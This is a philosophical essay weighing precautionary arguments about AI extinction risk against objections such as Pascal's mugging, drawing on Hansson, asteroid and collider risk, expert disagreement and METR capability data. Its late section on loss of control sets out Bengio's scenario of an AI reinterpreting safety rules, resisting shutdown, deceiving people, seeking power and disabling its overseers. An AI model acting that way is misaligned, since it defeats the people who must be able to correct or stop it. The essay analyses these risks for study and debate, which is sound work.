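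Another of his examples resembles the dispute about AI. One person advises another to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that thousands of things can kill, and that newspapers have lately said this about eggs, meat and milk. The first person replies that the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that about half of smokers die early from smoking. The smoker's answer is a good response to the bare claim that cigarettes can kill, but not to the evidence about how many smokers die. Similarly, a defender of the basic argument can answer the substitution objection with evidence, if there is any.

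Chappell's argument falls somewhere between the first person's two remarks. He goes beyond saying that ASI is possible by giving its arrival a 1% probability, but he gives no figure for the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive.

Relying on mere possibilities is a problem because there is no end to them. Effects spread in chaotic ways, so almost any act, or failure to act, could provoke a social conflict that grows into a war. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson quotes Michael King and his co-workers, who grant that a newly synthesized chemical might conceivably set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life. They think it would be ridiculous to ban chemical synthesis for that reason, and such a ban would also end the development of new medicines.

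People therefore consider only some of the possibilities. Hansson warns that they may limit themselves to those that somebody has already raised, and that they may pick the ones that suit what they already believe. A well-funded or passionate group on one side of a question makes both mistakes more likely.

### Two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which possibilities to set aside. One, the test of alternative effects, is to look for an opposite result of the same action. If that result is at least as plausible as the feared one and matters at least as much, the original argument fails. For instance, critics of insect-sized flying robots point out that armies could attack with them. But armies could also spy with them, and if states are less likely to fight when they know what the other side is doing, the robots might prevent wars. Critics can reply that terrorists might use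 the robots too, and defenders can reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves this dispute open, but adds in a note that if the two results matter equally, the objection to the robots fails but nobody has yet given a reason to build them.

Under the test of alternative causes, a possible harm is no reason to refrain from an action if the harm is just as plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it might create a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who don't. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do this, including whatever would get the money instead.

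The same reasoning helped to dispel the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben recalls that a German chemist went to court over this in 2008, and that physicists called the danger extremely unlikely but not impossible. Hansson notes that particles from space constantly strike the Earth with energies as high as the collider's or higher. If such collisions could destroy the planet, the collider would add little to the danger.

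Hansson's test of alternative causes also allows a different harm to stand in for the original one. This part of the test needs a correction, because a separate danger counts in favour of an action only if the action would reduce it. Suppose that a drug carries a 1% risk of death, and that the patient has a 1% risk of dying on the road whether or not she takes it. Dying on the road without the drug is as plausible as dying from the drug if she takes it, and just as bad. Read literally, the test therefore implies that she should take the drug.

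### The tests applied to AI

For AI, the action is developing ever more capable systems, and the harm is extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some other worries about AI, such as that it might widen inequality or help terrorists, are like the nano divide in that there must be some reason to think AI is worse in this respect than other technologies. Losing control to machines is different because it can't happen unless somebody builds the machines, so there is no equivalent of the particles from space.

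The more serious challenge is that slowing down advanced AI might deprive us of the means to stop another catastrophe. Cowen says that intelligent machines could help with other existential risks, and Leben develops this idea into a full argument. He finds it plausible both that AI will destroy humanity and that humanity will die out without it. He takes the second idea from Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which humans spread through the universe with the help of AI but still have to find a way to survive the universe's eventual heat death. Leben treats both catastrophes as infinite losses and argues that they cancel out once each is plausible enough to count. That leaves the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building it.

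The mathematics doesn't support this. If extinction is an infinite loss and has some chance of happening either way, both choices have an expected value of minus infinity. Adding a finite benefit, such as the end of poverty, doesn't change that value, so it can't make one choice better than the other. If extinction is instead an enormous but finite loss, the two dangers cancel only if they are equally probable. With eight billion lives at stake, a difference in probability of a tenth of a percentage point means a difference of eight million expected deaths.

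So we have to compare the probabilities, which depend on the choice we face. Heat death is so remote that a ten-year delay in AI makes no difference to it. A delay does this kind of harm only if a catastrophe strikes that earlier AI would have prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%, but add a 0.05% chance of some other catastrophe that AI could have stopped. The pause would lower the total risk by 0.15 percentage points. If it added 0.5% instead, it would raise the total by 0.3 points. Leben's argument gives us no reason to prefer one set of figures to the other.

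The mirror argument has some force against a pause, but little against research into how to control AI systems, because that research needn't delay anything. A critic could say that such research makes AI more useful and so hastens the danger. That is possible, but she would need to show that it is at least as plausible as the research doing some good.

The case for precaution is much weaker for the aliens and the deity. Weapons in orbit might deter the alien fleet, or might persuade the aliens that we are a threat. A ritual that pleases one god might enrage another. We have no grounds for thinking either precaution is more likely to help than to harm, so we can't use either possibility to decide what to do.

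By 2011 Hansson had built the two tests into a longer procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists examine them, so as to refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by whether they involve something new, whether the effects have limits in space and time, and whether they disturb complex systems.
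5. Look for a course of action that people will be able to defend in retrospect, however things turn out.

ASI would score high on all three criteria in the fourth step, because it would be new, extinction is worldwide and permanent, and economies and governments are complex systems. But an alien invasion would score just as high, so the screening has to happen in the earlier steps. For AI, the second step is the hard one. When people claimed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, researchers could compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, and found no difference. They could also look for a plausible mechanism, and nobody could offer one. As Hansson puts it, autism from the vaccine is possible only in the sense that autism from skipping ropes is possible, and the vaccine might equally well protect against autism. Nobody can compare planets with and without ASI, but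 people can still examine the proposed mechanisms by which it might do harm.

### The many gods

Pascal's wager raises a similar problem. Blaise Pascal argued in the *Pensées* (1670) that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs the finite pleasures a believer gives up. The many-gods objection is that other gods might exist too. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, give the example of a god who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes anyone whose motive for believing is to avoid future harm. If that god might exist, believing for Pascal's reasons also carries an infinite risk.

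Neil Manson raised this objection to arguments for precaution in 2002. According to Turner and Hartzell's summary of his analysis, every precautionary principle specifies a kind of damage, a state of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. In what he calls the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic, and it need only be possible for all anyone knows. He objects that the remedy might, for all anyone knows, also be catastrophic. Sharply cutting fossil fuel use, for example, might cause an economic collapse, which might lead to nuclear war. The principle would then require us both to make the cut and to avoid it.

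Manson concludes, in a passage quoted in the student essay *Final paper for PHIL321*, that the threat of catastrophe can't compel us to adopt a remedy unless we also know that the remedy won't lead to catastrophe. But nobody ever knows that about any remedy, or about doing nothing. The visitor who puts the pistol down might start a war by some absurd chain of events, but he should still put it down. Manson's objection succeeds against a principle that treats all possibilities alike, but it doesn't show that we must treat them alike when we have evidence for some and not for others.

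Some defenders of Pascal reply that only gods people really worship belong in the calculation. A defender of the basic argument could similarly say that only dangers people worry about deserve a response. This would exclude most of the silly cases, but it makes the first of the two mistakes Hansson describes, which is considering only dangers somebody has already raised.

Franklin complains in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that philosophers invent gods with strange motives, while risk analysts who make real decisions, such as safety engineers at nuclear plants, can't do the same. He has a point, but the engineers can ignore strange possibilities because they know a lot about how reactors fail. Nobody knows nearly as much about how ASI would fail, so it is harder to say which possibilities are strange enough to ignore.

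The comparison with Pascal is also inexact, because his wager uses an infinite reward to make up for any probability, however small. The basic argument, with its 1%, doesn't need to. (Whether a tiny probability of an enormous loss should count for anything is a separate puzzle, which philosophers discuss as Pascal's mugging.)

### Ten thousand small premiums

Even if none of the precautions conflicted, we couldn't afford them all. Suppose each imagined catastrophe deserves a premium of 0.01% of the world's output. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so each premium would be more than $10 billion a year, which may seem a small amount to pay for the survival of the species. But 10,000 such premiums would use up everything the world produces, and it's easy to imagine more risks. Cutting the premium to 0.001% would only raise the limit to 100,000 risks.

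Some precautions would protect against several dangers at once. A grain reserve, for example, is useful after a volcanic eruption, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. This lowers the total cost, but the number of imaginable dangers is unlimited, and most would need their own precautions.

Attention is also limited, and looking into 10,000 possible dangers takes far more of it than looking into one. Hansson complains that specialists in the ethics of brain science have spent their time on mind reading and mind control while neglecting the personality changes that some brain treatments can actually cause.

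The budget problem arises because the premium is the same for every danger, whatever its probability. But the probabilities can't all be high. If 10,000 independent dangers each had a 1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity in the coming decade, we should expect about a hundred such disasters, and the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or less than one in 10⁴³. History contains long stretches without any disaster on that scale, so nearly all imagined dangers must have a chance far below 1%. Someone with evidence can still assign 1% to a few dangers, but nobody can assign it to every danger that can't be ruled out. If premiums rise and fall with probability, adding more imagined dangers to the list need not bankrupt anyone.

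### Three ways out

A skeptic can reject the rule that a possible catastrophe calls for precautions. The commenter fergusq comes close to this in the thread under Chappell's post by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies on the person making the claim. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but as a general rule about what to do, it would let the visitor pull the trigger until somebody proved that the pistol was loaded. A narrower version, which requires stronger evidence for precautions that demand greater sacrifices, is more defensible. Someone who holds it can oppose a halt to AI development for lack of proof but can't use the same reason to oppose an inquiry that demands little sacrifice.

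Defenders of the basic argument usually prefer to keep the rule and add a test of specificity, so that a danger qualifies only if there is some evidence for it in particular, such as a plausible mechanism. Mathers, for example, says that AI differs from an arbitrary technology because large companies are trying to build it and leading scientists think they may succeed. It is hard to decide how much evidence to require, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. A low standard admits too many dangers, while a high one excludes the cases of scientific uncertainty that the principle was meant for. Fairness to skeptics also requires setting the standard before checking whether AI meets it, and applying the same standard to the collider and the nanomachines.

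One can also accept the conclusion for every imagined danger but make each response very small. Suppose a danger has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is eight deaths. At $10 million a death, the figure used earlier for the smoke alarm, removing the danger entirely would be worth at most $80 million. Ten thousand such dangers would justify spending at most $800 billion, less than 1% of a year's world output. But these sums depend heavily on the probability, which for such dangers is mostly guesswork. If the chance is one in a trillion, the $80 million becomes $80,000.

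Small responses sometimes work well. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all other water on Earth into itself and end life. Some called for precautions, but the substance's supposed properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. In 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments on genetic modification. They met the following February, decided that the dangers were manageable, and resumed with safeguards. Other precautions have been hard to withdraw. In the early 1980s many countries barred men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Hansson reported in 2020 that many still did, although better blood tests meant that a lifetime ban gave no more protection than a temporary one.

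Someone who answers the objection this way can agree with Chappell that AI deserves investigation and precautions, but think it deserves no more than polywater did. To justify more, a defender has to show that the danger from AI is more probable. If ASI has a 1% chance of arriving within the decade and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the expected loss is a million times that of a one-in-a-billion chance of everyone dying.

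## What separates AI risk from an arbitrary imagined danger

Defenders of the basic argument need evidence about AI in particular if they want a larger response to it than to polywater. In the comments on Chappell's post, David Mathers points to the large companies that say or hint that they are building AGI, and to a Nobel-winning scientist in the field who agrees that they may well be. He would be more skeptical of a technology that nobody serious was working on.

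He chose those tests with AI in mind, so it's no surprise that AI passes them. A fairer list would also work for dangers that nobody has to build. Each of the following would help to separate a credible danger from an arbitrary one:

1. Known science allows a mechanism by which it could do the harm.
2. If it is a technology, capable people with plenty of money are trying to build it.
3. Observers have already seen some of the signs one would expect if the danger were real.
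4. People with relevant knowledge are warning about it.
5. No opposite effect is equally plausible. (This is Hansson's test of alternative effects.)

None of these proves anything alone. Each raises the probability of a danger only to the extent that we would be less likely to see it if the danger weren't real. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | danger real) / P(evidence | danger not real)

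Suppose a danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If a sign is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, seeing that sign raises the chance to about 0.4%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 1.6%. But if the second sign is a warning from an expert who is only reacting to the first, raising the chance again counts the same evidence twice. This is a problem in estimating AI risk, because researchers, executives and investors read the same test results and listen to one another.

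### Asteroids, colliders and aliens

Asteroids do very well on this list, although nobody builds them. They have hit the Earth many times, and one about ten kilometres across probably killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers can also estimate how often they hit. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, generated five million simulated asteroids from a model of the real population and used a NASA service to calculate their paths over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives each asteroid a chance of about four in a billion per year. With roughly 22,800 real asteroids at least 140 metres across, one should hit about every 11,000 years.

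Three hits is a small number. Two would have given an estimate of one impact in about 17,000 years, and four would have given one in about 8,300. Earlier estimates, going back to 1941, range from one in 2,000 years to one in 100,000. That fiftyfold range is wide, but Vasco Grilo's and Scott Alexander's figures for human extinction differ by a factor of more than three million (though they cover different periods). The asteroid estimates have also stayed broadly similar as astronomers discovered thousands more asteroids, which suggests that the undiscovered ones resemble those we know about.

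Most of these impacts would devastate a region but not humanity as a whole. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth about once every 100 million years, according to Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids*. The chance of one in a given decade is therefore about one in ten million, which is also Grilo's figure for human extinction over the next ten years.

Astronomers can also check a particular threat. After they discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1% before further observations ruled out an impact, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. It still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 to rule that out too. The 3.1% was a reasonable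 estimate given the limited data, and the sensible precaution at that stage was to keep observing the asteroid.

The fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth also had a theoretical mechanism. Under some theories, the Large Hadron Collider could make microscopic black holes, and one that survived might slowly swallow the planet. Well-funded people were also building the machine. But nobody had seen any sign of such black holes, and the physicists who studied the danger dismissed it. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) repeats the cosmic-ray argument that Hansson uses, and adds that any microscopic black hole should decay before it reaches the detector wall.

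Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out what would happen if the black holes didn't decay. If one could consume the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, cosmic rays would also have made such black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars. Those stars are far denser than the Earth, so the black holes would have destroyed them much faster. But astronomers observe that these stars last too long for this to be happening.

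Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety argument can itself be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and S the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

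One in 1,000 is a fair estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which suggests that editors would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. An earlier collider at Brookhaven had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Their repaired argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known that in advance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no chain of human reasoning is reliable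 enough to support.

The correction also applies to skeptics who give very low estimates of AI risk. If Grilo allowed a one in 1,000 chance that his reasoning was mistaken, and a one in 1,000 chance of extinction in that case, his estimate would rise from one in ten million to about one in a million. Likewise, anyone who is 99.9% sure that ASI would kill everybody should become less sure after allowing for error.

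Any argument against an imaginary danger could contain a mistake, including the argument that no alien fleet is coming. But a flaw in a safety argument is alarming only if there was already something in particular to fear. Ord and colleagues consider the case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil would destroy the world, and the two possibilities balance out.

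An alien landing wouldn't break any law of physics, but it meets the other criteria on the list poorly. Axios' *U.S. investigation finds no evidence of confirmed extraterrestrial activity or technology* (2024) describes a review by the Pentagon office that studies unidentified objects in the sky. The office found that no official or academic investigation had confirmed a sighting of alien technology, and that many witnesses had mistaken classified American programs for it. According to The Debrief, the office's report for 2025 also found nothing exotic among the cases it resolved. Some cases remain unexplained, and Scientific American mentions pictures of blurry dots in the files that the government published on President Trump's orders. Such pictures are weak evidence of aliens, because people would probably take them whether or not aliens were visiting.

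We also don't know what effect an alien landing would have. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) covers a wide range of scenarios, some good and some bad, and complains that writers tend to assume whichever one reflects their own hopes or fears.

### Companies, experts and their motives

Companies are spending enormous sums to build advanced AI, while nobody is spending money to bring the aliens here. Mathers treats that spending as evidence of what well-informed people believe. fergusq replies that the companies have overwhelming reasons to lie. OpenAI might go bankrupt if it doesn't deliver AGI, so its executives would say AGI was close whatever they thought. Microsoft and Google would survive, but their shares might crash if they said it wasn't coming. If fergusq is right, we would hear the same statements whether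 or not AGI was near, so by Bayes' theorem the statements aren't evidence either way.

Mathers expects the companies to lie to some degree too, and to overestimate their own progress. But they have some reason not to promise so much that nobody believes them again. Outsiders also keep giving them money, and he thinks it's relatively hard to raise large sums for something that obviously won't work. He doubts that many investors would bet on a one in 1,000 chance of a big payoff.

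Investors do make mistakes, though. fergusq mentions the dot-com bubble and a Swedish startup valued at $6.6 billion, whose only product he describes as a wrapper around another company's language model. In his experience, the people who invest in AI don't understand it. Mathers replies that markets are supposed to be fairly efficient. Yarrow Bouchard answers that efficiency only makes the market hard for any one investor to beat, and that the market can still be wrong.

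The investment is better evidence than the executives' statements, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But it isn't clear what they are betting on. They can make a fortune from a company that sells coding tools and never builds AGI, and Mathers concedes that they may not take the talk of AGI seriously at all. So the investment is good evidence that AI will be useful but rather weak evidence that AGI is near.

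The money also makes success more likely, even if every executive is lying, because it pays for chips and researchers. How much it helps depends on what the present methods lack. If they mainly need more computing power, the money is decisive. If they need an entirely new idea, as fergusq believes, it helps much less, although it would still pay more people to look for one.

Mathers also names Geoffrey Hinton (the Nobel laureate), Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as experts who are worried. He adds that even Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of the idea that today's language models will lead to AGI, have suggested that AGI may be about ten years away, or ten to twenty. Neither man seems to think AGI within a decade or so is absurd, though they aren't endorsing current methods.

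fergusq objects that we should judge the scientists' arguments and not their reputations. He looked at a report from October 2025 by Bengio, Hinton and others, and found mostly benchmark results that he considers irrelevant to general intelligence. The report itself admits that AI systems do worse on realistic workplace tasks. He also cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that making current systems bigger would not be enough. He says the most important thing they lack is continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training.

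Mathers agrees that one should ask for arguments. But he says a person can misjudge an argument, so she should move her credence somewhat towards the experts' even when their arguments don't persuade her. He is right, but this weakens fergusq's position less than it may seem to, because the experts disagree and she should move towards the skeptical ones as well. The survey doesn't justify a figure far below 1% either, because up to 24% of respondents didn't say that bigger systems would fall short, and those who did may expect someone to soon find what those systems lack.

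UFOs are a better comparison than Hinduism, so Bouchard's exchange with Mathers over Hinduism doesn't settle how much expert opinion should count. Many intelligent people believe that aliens are visiting us, and some have spent years studying the subject. Bouchard contrasts them with climate scientists, at least 97% of whom agree that people are changing the climate. Unlike UFO believers, climate scientists form an expert community with established methods. Bouchard also argues that the online community in which many people worry about near-term AGI has a long record of fringe beliefs and failed predictions. Mathers replies that he was thinking of experts outside that community.

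AI researchers fall between the climate scientists and the UFO believers. They build the systems they talk about, and other people can test those systems. But they have no proven method for predicting inventions, and they disagree with each other about the risk. They know much more about how neural networks learn than about how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous AI system. Their warnings should raise our estimate of the risk, but they don't justify the deference we owe to climate scientists. Mathers more or less agrees, since he admits it isn't obvious that there is enough real expertise here to defer to.

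Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, warns against dismissing experts because of their supposed motives. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials were "appalled" by this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price concludes that people with something to lose will attack those who bring bad news, and that decision makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. He grants that the *Challenger* engineers had a much closer connection with the seals than AI researchers have with a system that doesn't exist yet.

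A company's financial interest affects the credibility of its claim that AGI is near, but has less bearing on a professor's warning that AGI would be dangerous. The journal *Nature* suggested in 2023 that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. By contrast, Bengio says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that those who oppose regulation often stand to gain from faster development. Both could be true of the same company, which may want investors to think its product is powerful and regulators to think it is safe.

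Bouchard's complaint that nobody can refute a 2% forecast of AGI within the decade is largely correct. If the decade passes without AGI, that result barely favours a forecast of 0.002% over one of 2%. If AGI arrives, the result favours the 2% forecast by a thousand to one, but by then it's too late to take precautions.

The same is true of any single forecast of an unlikely event, including the 3.1% for the asteroid. We trust that figure because astronomers use the same methods to predict the paths of thousands of asteroids, and we can check those predictions. AI forecasters have no comparable set of checked predictions for AGI. The person who says 0.002% has the same problem, so they can't claim to be more scientific. Both forecasters can, however, say what they expect to see in the meantime.

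### What the latest tests show

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited sign of AI progress. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, gives the tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It isn't how long the system can work without a break, and a system with a ten-hour horizon will fail half of the ten-hour tasks.

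Citing the technology site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. He also reports that the length of these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. If the trend continued, by late 2027 the models could complete tasks that take a person about ten weeks.

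The horizon estimates are uncertain, partly because long tasks are scarce. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR warned on its tracker that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. It has since added much longer ones, but in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The choice of statistical model also matters more as the systems approach the limit of the tests. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, though that is small next to a tenfold annual increase.

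A more serious limitation is that most of the original tasks involve software or research. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The systems also do better when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

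Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work because test designers choose tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show systems managing much shorter tasks than the charts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time in real use grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This is the best evidence against a simple extrapolation, but it covers only four months, and task length still increased during that time. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic.

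METR's researchers did work inside Anthropic, from August to late October, and reached a different result, which they published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI") reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though they were very unsure of that number.

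Anthropic's own recent estimates were lower. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi finds the report grim but unsurprising, and admits that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace.

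METR warns that its measure may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It saw nothing that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

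fergusq's worry about incentives applies here too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and it had the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's explanation is that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be so, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR is at least an outside body, and it published its complaints about the redactions along with its conclusions.

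This is far more evidence than anyone has for the alien fleet. Present methods have improved AI rapidly and measurably, and AI is probably helping to improve it further. The poor results on judgment suggest that something important is still missing, as fergusq said, but they don't justify 99% confidence that nobody will find it within a decade.

### From capability to loss of control

Better test scores raise P(A), the chance that ASI arrives, but hardly change P(C | A), the chance of catastrophe if it does. A time horizon measures what a system can do when given a task and scored on the result, and an obedient system could score as well as a treacherous one. Much of the disagreement among experts is about P(C | A). Neither Bengio nor LeCun treats AGI as a fantasy, but Bengio says that LeCun, a friend he has often debated, has very different views from his own on some of these issues.

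Bengio argues that people could lose control of an AI system because their instructions can be read in more than one way. Suppose they give the system a goal, G, and safety rules, S, probably in everyday language. If the system can easily achieve G within any reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for a reading of S that lets it achieve G, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to make a profit within the letter of the law. Governments can amend a law after someone exploits a loophole, but Bengio doubts that they would get many chances to correct the rules for an ASI.

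The loopholes might include ways to avoid being switched off, since a system that is off can't achieve G. The system could also find that gaining power or deceiving people helps it achieve G. Or somebody might deliberately give it the goal of preserving itself, and Bengio says a small minority of people would welcome AI overlords. In any of these cases, a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to disable the people who could stop it. Humans who want different things can often bargain, but he thinks bargains last only when neither side is confident of defeating the other.

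No part of this argument conflicts with known science, so AI risk meets the first condition on the list. But the argument is a chain of steps, and someone can doubt any of them. Engineers might learn to write better rules, or build systems that don't pursue goals so single-mindedly. Bengio replies that nobody has yet demonstrated a method that reliably controls even today's most advanced systems.

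Physicists could estimate that the collider's risk was tiny because white dwarfs had survived for billions of years, though Ord and colleagues warned that such an estimate could rest on a mistake. Nobody has a similar argument for ASI, which makes it hard to justify a figure like one in ten million. But the lack of a safety argument isn't itself evidence of disaster, since the collider was no more dangerous before Giddings and Mangano published their paper than after.

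The most direct evidence about control comes from cases in which an AI system does something its operators didn't want. Bengio wrote in 2024 that researchers had already detected tendencies of this kind. Such cases show that training and instructions don't always work. They are more likely if control is a hard problem than if it is an easy one, so they should raise P(C | A). How far they should raise it depends on what happens next. If the operators quickly notice and shut the system down, they have lost control of only one task. It would be much worse if the system hid what it was doing, and worse still if the operators found out and couldn't stop it. Even a long record of successful shutdowns would leave some doubt, because it would come from systems less capable than the ones Bengio fears.

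## Very small probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Nobody can remove every doubt about whether an advanced AI system is safe. If the possible loss is big enough, even a tiny probability of it produces a large expected loss, so expected-value reasoning seems to support almost any precaution. Skeptics often say that the basic argument for precaution works this way, and call it a "Pascal's mugging". Whether that is fair depends on which probability they mean and how small it is.

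### The mugger's offer

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But Yudkowsky points out that even if the chance that he isn't were a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction would hardly reduce it.

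Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a conversation with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day of life to him, and he thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers, and would use them to keep any promise, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain, in days, is

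10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

so he hands it over. If he had said 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days, with the same result. In general, if V is the promised payoff, p(V) is Pascal's credence that he would receive it, and c is what the wallet is worth to him, he should pay whenever

p(V) × V > c

The mugger chooses V, the value he promises Pascal. If value has no upper limit, he can always make V large enough that handing over the money has positive expected value, unless Pascal's credence in the promise falls at least as fast as V grows.

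Critics of Pascal's wager can say that the infinite rewards of rival gods cancel out. That reply is weaker against Pascal's mugging, where the stakes are finite and cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that paying the stranger was as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would suggest. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference between the two probabilities would decide whether to pay.

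### Believing bigger promises less

Bostrom's Pascal at first sensibly replies that there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much. But to resist every offer, Pascal has to keep lowering the probability he assigns in proportion to the amount promised, without limit, and he needs a reason to do so.

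Yudkowsky explains why a common formal version of Occam's razor doesn't supply the reason. Under Solomonoff induction, hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them start with lower probabilities. But writing 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only one more symbol than writing 3↑↑↑3, so the probability falls only a little while the number of victims grows enormously.

A better reason is that hardly anyone can be in such a powerful position. If one person decides the fate of N others, then somebody who doesn't know which of these people she is should give herself only about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. The number of lives she can expect to save by paying is then roughly N × 1/N, or one, multiplied by the small chance that the rest of the story is true, so she can keep her five dollars. But she would also have to keep them if the stranger split the sky open to prove his powers.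 That might make his story a trillion times more credible, but this is far too little to offset a starting probability of one in 3↑↑↑↑3, so she could never come to believe such a claim even if it were true.

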